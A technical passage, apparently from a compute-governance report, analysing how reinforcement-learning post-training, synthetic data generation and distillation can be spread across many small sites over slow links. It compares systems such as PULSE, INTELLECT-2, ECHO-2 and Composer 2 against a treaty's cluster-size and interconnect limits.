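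If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. In one experiment in *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training*, Li, Ju and Voigt (2026) generated eight answers to each of 64 prompts. They trained on only 32 groups, all with mixed rewards, so half the rollouts never had to be sent to the learner.

The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. If the old copy gave a token in the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and the learner has raised it to 0.65, the ratio r is 1.3. This is above the upper limit of 1.28, so raising the probability further no longer increases J. That token stops contributing to the gradient until the learner receives fresh rollouts.

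### Three flows of data

A reinforcement-learning run moves data along three routes. The table shows how much data each route carries for a model with 32 billion weights and a batch of 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each.

| Route | What travels | Size | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout workers to learner | Text, at 4 bytes per token | 0.16 GB in total | Once per batch |
| Learner to rollout workers | New weights, at 2 bytes each | 64 GB to each site | After each update, or less often |
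| Between parts of the learner | Gradients, at 4 bytes per weight | 128 GB from each copy of the model | Every training step |

The rollouts are small enough to pass through a single 100 Mbit/s connection in 13 seconds, and in practice many workers each send a small part. The learner may also need the probability that the old copy of the model gave each token, which roughly doubles the size. A model 20 times larger would produce no more rollout traffic if its answers were the same length.

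Tasks that use tools add many small messages between the model and its test computers. Gao and colleagues measured at most 2.7 MB per exchange and an average transfer delay of 0.02 seconds. A software task takes 30 to 50 turns, so a link with a 0.1-second delay would add a few seconds to a cycle that lasts minutes. Gao and colleagues conclude that a stable connection matters more for this traffic than a fast one.

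In this example, the weights are 400 times larger than the rollouts, and they grow with the model. At two bytes each, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up 1.3 terabytes. But the weights travel only from the learner to the rollout workers, and every worker needs the same file, so the learner needs to upload it only once and relay machines can pass on copies. If the new file arrives late, a worker can keep generating rollouts with the previous weights.

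Gradient exchange can't be delayed in the same way, because the copies of the model inside the learner have to average their gradients at every step. Only this third kind of communication resembles pre-training.

The learner uses a minority of the hardware. Alibaba used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights on more than 3,000 accelerators, with five generating rollouts for every one in the learner. The learner, which needed fast links, therefore had about 500 accelerators. Even with that split, it spent up to 62% of a cycle waiting for enough finished rollouts, so more rollout workers would have helped more than a bigger learner.

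### Waiting for weights or working with old ones

In a synchronous run, the two groups take turns. The learner waits until the last rollout in the batch finishes, and then the rollout workers wait for new weights. Every rollout comes from the latest model, but the machines are idle much of the time. In some tasks Sheng and colleagues examined, the 99th-percentile rollout was ten times as long as the median, so most of the batch finished long before the last few rollouts. A slow link adds to the idle time because neither group can work during the weight transfer.

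In an asynchronous run, the learner trains on rollouts from a slightly older model while the workers generate the next batch and new weights are sent in the background. Gao and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which the learner always works one cycle behind, on a 32-billion-weight model and found it 1.52 times as fast as a well-optimised synchronous run on the same number of accelerators. RollArt, which also matches tasks to chips and handles each rollout separately, was 2.05 times as fast.

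Asynchronous operation also reduces the time lost to a slow transfer. RollArt's learner and some of its rollout workers were in separate clusters. Writing the weights of the 32-billion-weight model to a shared store took 127 seconds, and the workers needed another 30 seconds to fetch them. The workers would have lost all 157 seconds if they had stopped for the transfer, but they kept working through most of it and lost 9.6 seconds. The connection between the clusters was nominally 200 Gbit/s, but the weights crossed it at about 4 Gbit/s, well under the treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s.

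### What staleness does to learning

GRPO works best when the rollouts come from the learner's current model. An older copy makes mistakes that the learner has already corrected and misses approaches that the newer model would try. The ratio r partly corrects for this by giving more weight to tokens that have become more likely. But it is calculated separately for each token, given the text before it, and doesn't account for how likely the newer model would be to write that text.

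A complete correction would multiply the ratios of all the earlier tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, ratios of 1.001 multiply to about 22,000, so a few rollouts would dominate the update. GRPO avoids this instability but introduces some bias. Staleness also makes the clip discard more data, because some tokens are already past the clip limits when the learner first processes them.

Systems limit the lag in different ways. RollArt sets a maximum, α. When the learner is at version n, it accepts only rollouts that began with version n − α or later and aborts the rest. Gao and colleagues use α = 1. Raising it to 2 sped up early training but slightly slowed later progress towards the target score, and settings up to 6 made a cycle at most 1.22 times as fast. Strict limits probably also bias the training data towards short answers, because the longest rollouts are the most likely to exceed the limit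 and be aborted.

Laminar sets no fixed limit on staleness. Each worker fetches the newest weights whenever it finishes its batch, so a rollout's staleness depends on how long it took to generate. If a few long answers hold up a worker, a manager program moves them to another worker with the same version of the model so that the first can update. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026) control staleness through the queue of finished rollouts. Rollouts get older as they wait, so workers pause before starting new ones when the queue is too full. They ran this on Huawei Ascend 910B3 accelerators and saw no visible harm to learning, so the division of labour doesn't depend on Nvidia's hardware.

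Reinforcement-learning systems differ in how they handle rollouts that are unfinished when new weights arrive. RollArt pauses them, loads the new weights and continues, so one answer can come from two versions of the model. Sheng and colleagues report that mixing versions this way slows learning, and their system, Laminar, finishes each rollout on the version that started it.

The acceptable amount of lag is also unsettled. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation of up to eight steps, compared with RollArt's one. Part of the difference may come from how steps are counted, because a learner can take several steps on one batch before it publishes a new version.

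### How link speed sets the lag

If each site downloads a version, uses it, and downloads the next in the background, a rollout's staleness is roughly

staleness = (transfer time + waiting time + generation time) / time between updates

Waiting time is the period when a site keeps using one version because the next is still on its way. Suppose the 32-billion-weight model is again updated every 10 minutes and its rollouts last 500 seconds. Sending the 64 GB file over a 100 Mbit/s link takes 85 minutes, so by the time a rollout finishes, the version that produced it is roughly 9 to 18 updates old, beyond every limit mentioned above. A file 100 times smaller would arrive in 51 seconds, and the rollouts would be at most one or two updates old.

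Data centres use fast links to distribute new weights quickly. In Laminar, the learner sends its weights to one relay, which runs in the ordinary memory of a rollout machine, and immediately resumes training. The relay splits the file into pieces and passes them down a chain of machines, each of which forwards one piece while receiving the next. Broadcasting a model with 72 billion weights to 127 other relays took less than 1.6 seconds, while rollouts last hundreds or thousands of seconds.

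At two bytes per weight, that broadcast moved 144 GB to each machine at 720 Gbit/s or more. The same file would take 19 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s link and more than three hours at 100 Mbit/s. An interconnect cap could forbid the network that made the broadcast this fast. The chain would still work at any speed, and its transfer time barely depends on the number of sites, but a developer with slow links needs a smaller file to keep the broadcast short.

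### Sending only the weights that changed

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's weights are the same for the rollout workers before and after a typical update. Miahi works at Covenant AI, the startup behind Covenant-72B, and Belilovsky at Mila and Concordia University. Their method, PULSE, has separate parts for sending weights to rollout workers and for exchanging updates within the learner.

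The explanation is rounding. The learner stores a precise 32-bit version of each weight, but both it and the workers run the model with 16-bit versions in a format called BF16. This format has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so near 0.01, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart.

Each step of reinforcement learning moves a weight by much less than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values. Almost all developers use a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent size, so a large gradient doesn't produce a large change. Each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, a setting that is around 0.000003 in these runs, or about a twentieth of the gap. The rounded 16-bit weight therefore usually stays the same. The 32-bit version keeps the change, and after enough steps in the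 same direction the rounded value moves too.

Larger weights have wider gaps between representable values. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky analysed, 95% to 98% of weights were large enough that rounding would erase a typical update. The measured share of unchanged weights was even higher, about 99%, partly because successive gradients often point in opposite directions and cancel. The gradients were almost never zero, so compressing them the same way would save very little.

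The weight-sending part, PULSESync, uses this as follows:

1. After an update, the learner rounds its weights to 16 bits and compares them with the previous rounded version.
2. It lists the positions that changed and their new values. It stores the distance from one position to the next, which takes less space than the full position.
3. It compresses the list with an ordinary lossless program and uploads it with a checksum, a short code computed from the complete new model.
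4. Each worker overwrites the listed weights and recomputes the checksum to confirm that its copy matches the learner's exactly.

The worker copies in the new values instead of adding changes to the old ones, so rounding errors can't build up over many updates. The learner publishes a full copy of the model every 50 updates. If a worker misses an update or the checksum fails, it downloads the latest full copy and then the patches published since.

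For a model with 7 billion weights, this cuts the file from 14 GB to about 140 MB. If workers compute for 50 seconds between transfers and wait during each one, the utilisation formula gives 90% at about 0.2 Gbit/s, compared with 20 Gbit/s for the full file. If the transfer overlapped with generation, 22 Mbit/s would be enough to keep up. A cap would therefore slow weight synchronisation for a model of this size only if it pushed links below ordinary broadband speeds.

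Miahi and Belilovsky also ran PULSESync over the public internet. The learner was a single Nvidia B200 with a connection of about 400 Mbit/s. Anonymous volunteers generated rollouts on hardware they didn't have to disclose, and other participants checked that each rollout came from the right version of the model. The researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models, one on maths and one on programming, three times each. Uploads averaged 108 MB, about 1/130 the size of the full model, and took place roughly every six minutes, for an average rate of 2.4 Mbit/s. Success rates on held-out problems rose by about 50 percentage points in both tasks, and every checksum matched.

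The size of the saving depends on the learning rate. The internet test used 0.000001, and at the more common 0.000003 the reduction was about 79-fold. Rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so most weights appear unchanged at the rates that work for reinforcement learning. Pre-training uses rates 100 to 1,000 times higher, so the method wouldn't carry over to it. The age of the workers' copy matters much less than the learning rate. When the copy was up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5% of weights still stayed the same from one step to the next.

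The sparsity measurements cover only models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, trained for 400 steps with Adam. Other optimisers, such as Muon, may change more weights per step. The explanation depends on the magnitude of individual weights rather than their number, which gives some reason to expect similar savings in larger models. A 100-fold reduction would shrink a DeepSeek-V3-sized model's 1.3 TB to 13 GB, which would take less than two minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s, but the experiments didn't test models near that size.

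### Training a small adapter instead

A developer can also train fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and adds a pair of narrow matrices to each layer it modifies. A square layer with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. A rank-64 adapter for it has two matrices of 4,096 by 64, or about 524,000 weights, 32 times fewer. The learner only has to send the adapter. For a 1.7-billion-weight model, Li and colleagues' rank-64 adapter takes up 139.5 MB, compared with 3.4 GB for the full model.

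The rounding trick saves little data on adapters. In a test by Li and colleagues, each update changed about 61% of an adapter's 16-bit values, and sending only the changed values and their positions cut the data sent by just 16%. Their learning rate was 0.0003, a hundred times PULSE's, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

HiLo sends the gradient instead of the new weights. The learner compresses the gradient by keeping only its strongest directions, and saves the remainder to add to the next gradient. The learner and the rollout workers then apply the same compressed gradient with the same optimiser, so they arrive at the same adapter. In a test of 60 updates, a worker's copy matched the learner's exactly at every check. Each update for the 1.7-billion-weight model was 2.3 MB, or 1.6% of the adapter's size.

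Quality was slightly lower with HiLo than when the learner sent the full adapter. On logic puzzles, the model found the right answer in at least one of four attempts 81.6% of the time with HiLo and 83.2% with the full adapter. On number puzzles, with a 0.6-billion-weight model, the scores were 63.7% with HiLo and 64.0% with the full adapter. With eight workers at 62.5 Mbit/s each, HiLo cut the time for an update from 33 seconds to 16. With no limit on link speed, it was slightly slower than sending the full adapter, because compressing and replaying the gradient takes time.

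This evidence is weaker than PULSE's. The models were smaller, the slow links were simulated inside one cluster, and the matching test used identical chips on both sides. A stronger teacher model also guided training in both experiments, so neither tested GRPO alone. Adapters also limit what a model can learn. Li and colleagues cite evidence that low-rank adapters are enough for some reinforcement-learning tasks but not for supervised fine-tuning or continued pre-training. A developer who wants to make large changes to a model may therefore still need to send full weights.

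### Splitting the learner

PULSELoCo, the second part of PULSE, reduces the learner's gradient traffic. It adapts DiLoCo so that each site sends only the parts of its update that would change a 16-bit weight and saves the rest for later rounds. Miahi and Belilovsky tested it with four copies of the learner on models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. By the end of training, PULSELoCo's maths scores matched those of ordinary DiLoCo, which in most settings stayed close to the scores of a learner that averages gradients at every step.

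For the 7-billion-weight model, each copy sent 1.77 GB per merge instead of 30.5 GB. With 50 seconds of computing between merges, each copy would need a 2.6 Gbit/s link for 90% utilisation, compared with 44 Gbit/s for ordinary DiLoCo. That would bring a small learner's traffic under the treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold as well. However, these link speeds are calculated from the size of the data, and the four copies ran on accelerators with fast links inside one machine.

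Staleness limits a split learner more than it limits DiLoCo in pre-training, where sites often train alone for 30 to 100 steps. In reinforcement learning, the rollout workers use the last merged model while each copy of the learner drifts away from it. Training became unstable when Miahi and Belilovsky went beyond eight steps between merges with Qwen models and four with a Llama model. Averaging the learner's copies also makes training less efficient, as it does in pre-training over many sites, where it is the main source of inefficiency. Four copies are too few to show how fast this loss grows as more are added.

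## INTELLECT-2 and later reinforcement-learning runs over slow links

Miahi and Belilovsky's run over the public internet used models with 7 billion weights. An earlier, larger run produced INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that Prime Intellect released in May 2025. Volunteers generated its rollouts on their own machines and sent them in over the internet. In *INTELLECT-2*, the post that launched the run, the company said this kind of training gave decentralised projects their first chance of reaching state-of-the-art performance.

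### How INTELLECT-2 worked

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, a model that its developer had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect ran the learner on a cluster of its own. Anyone with suitable hardware could join as a rollout worker. One cycle went as follows:

1. The learner uploaded its new weights, 62 GB, to a set of relay servers. The relays passed the file on in pieces, so workers could start downloading before the upload had finished.
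2. Each worker confirmed with a checksum that its copy was complete, then generated answers to maths and programming problems. A formula based on the worker's address picked the problems, so that nobody could choose easy ones.
3. The worker scored its answers as right or wrong and uploaded them. Validator machines checked the files.
4. The learner trained on a batch of 4,096 rollouts, 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and published the next version.

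A volunteer might cheat, for example by generating answers with a smaller model. To prevent this, each worker recorded the model's internal state every 32 tokens and sent a short fingerprint of those states with every rollout. A validator ran the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass and compared the resulting states with the fingerprint. This can be 100 times faster than generating the text, and it detects the use of a different or more heavily compressed model. Fingerprinting slowed the workers by only about 1%. Workers who failed a check were penalized and removed. The published checks on the scores were weaker, since they tested only whether the values fell within set bounds.

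A company that owns all its rollout workers needs none of these checks, so its task is easier than Prime Intellect's was. As INTELLECT-2's only operator, Prime Intellect controlled the learner, the relays, the validators and the program that assigned the work, and a government could have ordered it to stop.

### Hiding a 14-minute transfer

The learner trained on rollouts generated with the weights it had published two batches earlier. This lag gave the workers time to download the weights and generate answers while the learner worked on other rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues report timings for two runs, one with target answer lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and one with 2,000 to 10,000. The last two rows of the table are derived from the first three.

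| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's time for one batch | 22 min | 21 min |
| Sending new weights to the workers | 14 min | 14 min |
| Collecting a checked batch after that | 22 min | 29 min |
| From new weights to a full batch | 36 min | 43 min |
| Time allowed by a lag of two batches | 44 min | 42 min |

By these rounded figures, the run with short answers had eight minutes to spare and the other had none. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the learner was almost never idle in either run.

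Sending 62 GB in 14 minutes takes about 590 Mbit/s, which is roughly a fortieth of the treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold but nearly twice the average American download speed of 310 Mbit/s that Rahman gives. At that average, the transfer would take 27 minutes and the short-answer run would need a lag of three batches. At 100 Mbit/s, the transfer alone would take 83 minutes, almost as long as four batches.

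INTELLECT-2 sent the full weights every time. Miahi and Belilovsky shrank updates about 130-fold by sending only the changed weights, at a learning rate about three times INTELLECT-2's 0.0000003. The same method would probably have cut INTELLECT-2's transfer to a minute or less.

There is little evidence that the lag did no harm. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights at lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as fast as in a synchronous run. But they limited that model to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than INTELLECT-2 used, and they report no synchronous comparison for the 32-billion-weight model.

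### The split between learner and workers

Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio of worker to learner FLOP as 4.5 to 1 in their results and about 4 to 1 in their discussion, so 80% to 82% of the compute ran on volunteers' machines. Those machines probably made up an even larger share of the hardware, because generation leaves much of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity unused.

Some of this imbalance was deliberate. GRPO learns only from problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the workers kept generating until the learner had a full batch of such problems. Jaghouar and colleagues call this convenient because the extra inference gave more volunteers something to do. They expect the workers' share of the compute to grow as tasks get harder and correct answers rarer.

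At this ratio, a developer whose learner stayed at the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could use another 64 to 72 elsewhere, for a total of about five times the limit. This would still break the treaty, which also counts accelerators that work together over any network, but inspectors would have to find many small sites instead of one medium-sized one.

### A small gain from a strong starting point

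| Test | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest gain in the table, on AIME 2024, is two thirds of one problem, since the test has 30 problems. Jaghouar and colleagues think the drop on IFEval probably came from training only on maths and programming. The model also failed to learn to let users choose how long it should think, which was one of its two goals.

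QwQ-32B was hard to improve. Jaghouar and colleagues say that its earlier reinforcement learning left little room for general gains. They suspect that it also made training less stable, since a sister model built on the same pre-trained weights was easier to train. The project was also short. All the runs together took two weeks, enough time for about 900 batches of 22 minutes each if they ran one after another. Prime Intellect says in its *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) that stronger gains would probably need a better base model, better data or better tasks.

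INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that volunteers can supply most of the compute for reinforcement learning over internet connections of several hundred megabits a second without leaving the learner idle. The model barely improved, so the run is weak evidence that such a setup can produce large gains in capability. The run was also small by frontier standards, and Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username. It did not test pre-training, which another company had already done in the ordinary way, and the learner stayed within one cluster. Prime Intellect planned to distribute the learner as well, by merging separately trained models or by using DiLoCo.

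### ECHO-2 and the price of a slow link

In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their system with centralised training, a comparison INTELLECT-2 lacked. They describe INTELLECT-2 as having spread its training workers among volunteers too, but Jaghouar and colleagues describe a trusted training cluster. ECHO-2 has a central learner, which ran on four Nvidia A100s in the main tests. Rollouts come from RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, over links that Song and colleagues deliberately slowed to wide-area speeds.

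ECHO-2 publishes new weights only once every few updates. The learner never has to wait if the workers can receive the weights and generate enough rollouts before the next publication:

κ × T_train ≥ T_bcast + κ × R / μ

Here κ is the number of updates between publications, T_train is the learner's time per update, T_bcast is the time to send the weights to the workers, R is the number of rollouts per update, and μ is the number of rollouts the workers together generate per second.

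Suppose an update takes 1,631 seconds and a broadcast takes 1,437, as Song and colleagues report from two of their tests. If the learner publishes every second update, publications are 3,262 seconds apart. The broadcast leaves 1,825 seconds for generating two batches, so the developer needs 1.8 times as many workers as with an instant broadcast. That multiple rises to 8.4 if the learner publishes every update and falls to 1.2 if it publishes every fifth. A developer can therefore make up for a slow link by adding rollout hardware or by using older rollouts. When Song and colleagues varied the number of workers, the learner's idle time fell to almost nothing near the number the formula predicted.

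By default, ECHO-2 sets the maximum lag one update higher than κ. Rewards and accuracy stayed within about 5% of a synchronous run with a lag of up to six updates, but training broke down at 11. A lag of six would allow one publication every five updates, which is the low-bandwidth end of the example above.

With an 8-billion-weight model, ECHO-2 matched the AIME accuracy of centralised training for 33% to 36% less money, although each update took about 8% longer than in the synchronous version. Most of the saving comes from differences in rental prices. Song and colleagues assumed $3.06 an hour for an A100 on Google Cloud and $0.35 for an RTX 5090 on a marketplace for spare hardware, and the centralised runs used eight A100s while ECHO-2 used four. A developer who could rent A100s more cheaply would save less.

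In a test with QwQ-32B, ECHO-2's saving shrank to 4.6%, and the rewards followed a similar path to the baseline's. ECHO-2 ran its rollouts on 76 RTX 5090s, while the baseline used Prime Intellect's own software on ten H100s with an idealised fast network. For a cluster-size limit, the size of the saving matters less than the fact that dozens of consumer cards on slow links replaced a few data-centre chips on fast ones without raising the cost or visibly reducing quality.

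The learner's upload speed can also be a bottleneck. A learner with 300 Mbit/s of upload can feed only three workers directly if each downloads at 100 Mbit/s. ECHO-2 therefore passes the file along chains of workers, much as Laminar does. In one test with nine machines, the broadcast took 1,437 seconds with the chains and 1,830 seconds without them, and without them the learner waited 132 seconds at each step. Li and colleagues point out that every worker in both INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 still receives the full policy, and Song and colleagues leave smaller updates to future work. ECHO-2 has also not been tested with models above 70 billion weights or with learners split between sites.

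### Why INTELLECT-3 used an ordinary cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, without volunteers and released it in November 2025. It is a mixture of experts, in which only 12 billion of the 106 billion weights process each token. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work on 512 Nvidia H200s in 64 machines, joined by 400 Gbit/s links. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory.

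Senghaas and colleagues don't explicitly say why they dropped the volunteers, but their account suggests several reasons. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on about 217 billion tokens of example answers, with all 512 accelerators working as one synchronous group. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight and token, that stage took about 1.6×10^22 FLOP. Although it is post-training, it exchanges gradients at every step, as pre-training does. Senghaas and colleagues say the slowest gradient exchange sets the pace of distributed training, so they chose fast links and tested them before every run.

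The tasks also became more complex. INTELLECT-2 ran the model's programs on the volunteers' machines, which Jaghouar and colleagues considered safe enough only for simple programming problems. INTELLECT-3 learned to repair real software, search the web and use other tools. Its programming tasks alone ran on more than 4,000 isolated test computers at once.

Transfer time probably wasn't the obstacle. At two bytes each, the 106 billion weights come to 212 GB, which would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. An update took about 25 minutes, so the transfer would have lasted about two updates, and Senghaas and colleagues accepted rollouts up to eight updates old. How much lag training could tolerate depended on the algorithm. In early tests at a lag of eight updates, rewards collapsed with GSPO but not with the algorithm the team was using at the time.

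Reinforcement learning used 60 of the 64 machines, 16 for the learner and 44 for rollouts. Each rollout machine ran its own copy of the model without exchanging data with the others, and throughput grew in proportion to the number of machines. A machine's eight H200s have half the computing speed that the treaty allows in an unregistered cluster, and their 1,128 GB of memory is under the limit of 1,280 GB. A developer could therefore have put each of the 44 machines at a different site. The learner's 128 H200s couldn't be split up this way, and the memory limit would allow only nine of them at one unregistered site.

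### Reinforcement learning on a model near a trillion weights

By June 2026, Prime Intellect was using its software to train much larger models. The company's post *RL at 1T Scale* describes training GLM-5, another mixture of experts, on software-engineering tasks with 28 H200 machines. The title refers to a trillion weights, but the post's memory calculation uses 800 billion. Each step covered 256 rollouts of up to 131,000 tokens and took less than five minutes.

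This performance test appears to have run on a single cluster, so it isn't evidence about slow links. But it does show that reinforcement learning on a very large model can need little hardware. At eight accelerators per machine, the run used 224 H200s, whose combined computing speed is about 1/450 of the level at which Executive Order 14110 required owners to report a cluster.

Some details of the run would make it harder to spread out than INTELLECT-2:

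- **Faster steps.** The workers run the model with one byte per weight. Sending all 800 GB every five minutes would need 21 Gbit/s, compared with about 0.4 Gbit/s to send INTELLECT-2's weights once per batch. Sending only the changes could bring this back below 1 Gbit/s.
- **Larger rollout groups.** Prime Intellect gets the best throughput when it spreads the experts of one model over 32 or more accelerators, which exchange data at every layer of the model. A rollout site of that size would exceed the treaty's limit, although it would still be tiny beside a frontier cluster.
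- **More data from the workers.** The learner can choose different experts for a token than the worker did, which destabilises training. The workers therefore send a record of their choices with each rollout.

The last of these, the record of expert choices, weakens the rule that rollouts are small. If GLM-5 uses eight experts in each of its 78 layers, a worker has to report 624 choices per token. At one byte per choice, the record for a batch of 256 maximum-length rollouts takes up 21 GB, compared with 0.13 GB for the text alone. Sending it over a five-minute step takes about 0.6 Gbit/s. Prime Intellect reports that this traffic can reach tens of gigabits a second in large deployments, which is around or above the treaty's threshold. Developers can leave the record out, but Prime Intellect says including it cuts the mismatch between workers and learner about tenfold.

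### Rollouts in several data centres

The first of the 2026 runs across data centres is small and well measured. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which 16 accelerators in one data centre trained a 9-billion-weight model while eight in another generated rollouts. Ordinary networking at 200 Gbit/s connected the machines. One group of rollout accelerators could fetch the weights over the long link, and others could then copy them locally in 0.45 seconds. A complete step took 60 seconds, compared with 68 with a standard transfer tool. The link was eight times faster than the treaty's threshold, but the model is only 18 GB at two bytes per weight, so 2.4 Gbit/s would have been enough to send it once per step.

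A much larger example is Composer 2, a model that the coding-software company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that separate groups of machines ran training and rollouts highly asynchronously. According to a newsletter summary of that report, Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 Report Deep Dive*, the model has 1.04 trillion weights, and the run used accelerators in three regions and machines without accelerators in four. The weights went through Amazon's ordinary storage service to Fireworks, a company that runs models for other developers.

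Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives the supplier's own figures for an example of this setup. The full model is 1,024 GiB (1,100 GB), but the average update was 20.3 GiB, about 2% of that, because more than 98% of the 16-bit weights don't change from one version to the next. Distributing an update to clusters around the world takes a few minutes. These numbers are plausible, since a site with a 1 Gbit/s connection would receive the update in about three minutes and the full model in two and a half hours.

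Fireworks also says its method cut traffic by 94% over 50 steps, a smaller reduction than the size of the updates suggests. Sending two full copies of the model and 48 updates would give that figure, and the full copies would make up two thirds of the remaining traffic. A site that already has a correct copy could skip the full copies and reduce traffic further.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports small updates, 32 to 54 times smaller than the full weights and up to about 100 times smaller after compression. In a 500-step test on a 30-billion-weight mixture of experts, training with these updates gave exactly the same results as training with full updates. Together with Fireworks' figures, this partly answers the doubt about whether Miahi and Belilovsky's savings would hold for models above 7 billion weights.

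Fireworks and Cursor both say that Composer 2's rollouts ran in several regions. Fireworks quotes Federico Cassano of Cursor as saying that the run used "3 (sometimes 4) different clusters around the world." But Fireworks sells this service and gives no comparison with the same run in a single cluster. Composer 2 is therefore credible evidence that a company can spread rollouts for a trillion-weight model across continents, but it doesn't show how much the lag reduced quality or increased the compute needed.

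Claims from other suppliers are harder to assess. Baseten says in *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* that it sends updates of GLM-5.3, a large open model, to independent clusters around the world in under 40 seconds and interrupts generation for six seconds. This claim is about the speed of its delivery network, not a finished model that anyone could test. Baseten's customers run the learner themselves and rent only the rollouts.

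Composer 2's rollouts ran in commercial data centres under contract, so the training run was distributed but not decentralised. Cloud providers' records could in principle reveal such a run, but Fireworks says that for customers who bring their own learner, the rollout service is a normal inference deployment with a few additions. A provider that looked only for large training jobs could miss it.

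All of these systems keep the learner in one place. Fireworks says the learner needs "dense, tightly coupled hardware". In the talk *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, Jiang (2026), an engineer at the cloud company Modal, also recommends keeping training on fast links and moving the rollouts to wherever accelerators are free.

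## Synthetic data and inference-time scaling under a cluster-size limit

Rollouts can run almost anywhere, but a reinforcement-learning run still needs a learner with fast links. Two other uses of inference, synthetic data generation and inference-time scaling, need no learner while the model runs. Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another, and it can be stored for months before use. Inference-time scaling uses more compute on each answer from a finished model without changing its weights.

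### A synthetic-data pipeline with numbers

In the summer of 2025, Prime Intellect asked volunteers to generate a training set instead of rollouts. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes four million answers, most of which show the model's step-by-step reasoning. The pipeline worked as follows:

1. Prime Intellect collected more than 20 kinds of task, from maths and programming to puzzles and strict formatting exercises, and wrote programs to check the answers.
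2. Volunteers' machines ran DeepSeek-R1-0528, which the company considered the best open reasoning model at the time, on a smaller set of harder tasks.
3. The checking programs scored the answers. Only answers with full marks entered the verified set, or answers with more than 0.7 on tasks that allow partial credit.
4. Three smaller models attempted all the checkable tasks, and the share they solved became a difficulty rating.

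The difficulty rating is used to choose problems for later reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model didn't improve at all when trained on an unfiltered set of maths problems, but did once they removed the problems it always solved. For INTELLECT-2, they took problems from an earlier dataset, SYNTHETIC-1, and kept only those that a small model solved in at most six of eight attempts.

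The run attracted 1,253 accelerators in three days. Of these, 736 were H100s or H200s in machines of eight, and many of the rest were consumer graphics cards. Together, the H100s and H200s had 46 times the computing speed that the treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in an unregistered cluster, but no single machine had more than half the allowed speed.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and fits in one machine with eight H200s. Prime Intellect also allowed two machines with eight H100s each to split the model, each holding half the layers. Together they have 16 H100s and 1,280 GB of memory, exactly the treaty's limit. For each token, the first machine sends the second about 7,000 intermediate numbers, or 14 KB, so 1,000 tokens a second takes 0.11 Gbit/s. Delay is a bigger problem than bandwidth, because the model can't start a token until it has finished the previous one. If a round trip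 takes 50 milliseconds, an answer grows by at most 20 tokens a second. Prime Intellect therefore grouped machines that were close together.

The dataset is small. If the average answer were 5,000 tokens long, four million of them would take up 80 GB, and collecting them over three days would need a total of 2.5 Mbit/s. Generating them would take about 1.5×10^21 FLOP, less than a sixth of the level at which the treaty requires approval for a training run. SYNTHETIC-2 is good evidence that scattered machines can generate training data with one of the largest open models, but it doesn't show how good a model trained on that data would be, because the project released a dataset and no model.

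### Distillation and whose chips do the work

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text, as in SYNTHETIC-2, or from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Probabilities carry more information per token, but a developer usually needs the teacher's weights to get them all. When the teacher belongs to someone else, a developer can still distill it using only its text.

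Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run the teacher, and train the student. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that existing policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. In an early example, training DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, and DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights.

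The three parts can also belong to different organisations. Microsoft trained its phi-4 model partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls phi-4 an extreme case. According to a 2026 model card, NVIDIA used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write reasoning traces, candidate solutions and records of choosing the best of several attempts. Compilers and numerical checks then filtered the results. In SYNTHETIC-2, DeepSeek trained the teacher, volunteers on several continents ran it, and anyone who downloads the dataset can train a student.

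A cluster-size limit can restrict the training of new teacher models, but teachers with public weights already exist. Generating synthetic text with a teacher is loosely coupled, and a customer who buys the text from a model provider needs no accelerators to generate it. Training the student still requires gradient exchange, so a developer pre-training a large model on synthetic text faces the same cluster limits as with human text. Rules also differ on whether the compute used to generate the text counts towards the student's total.

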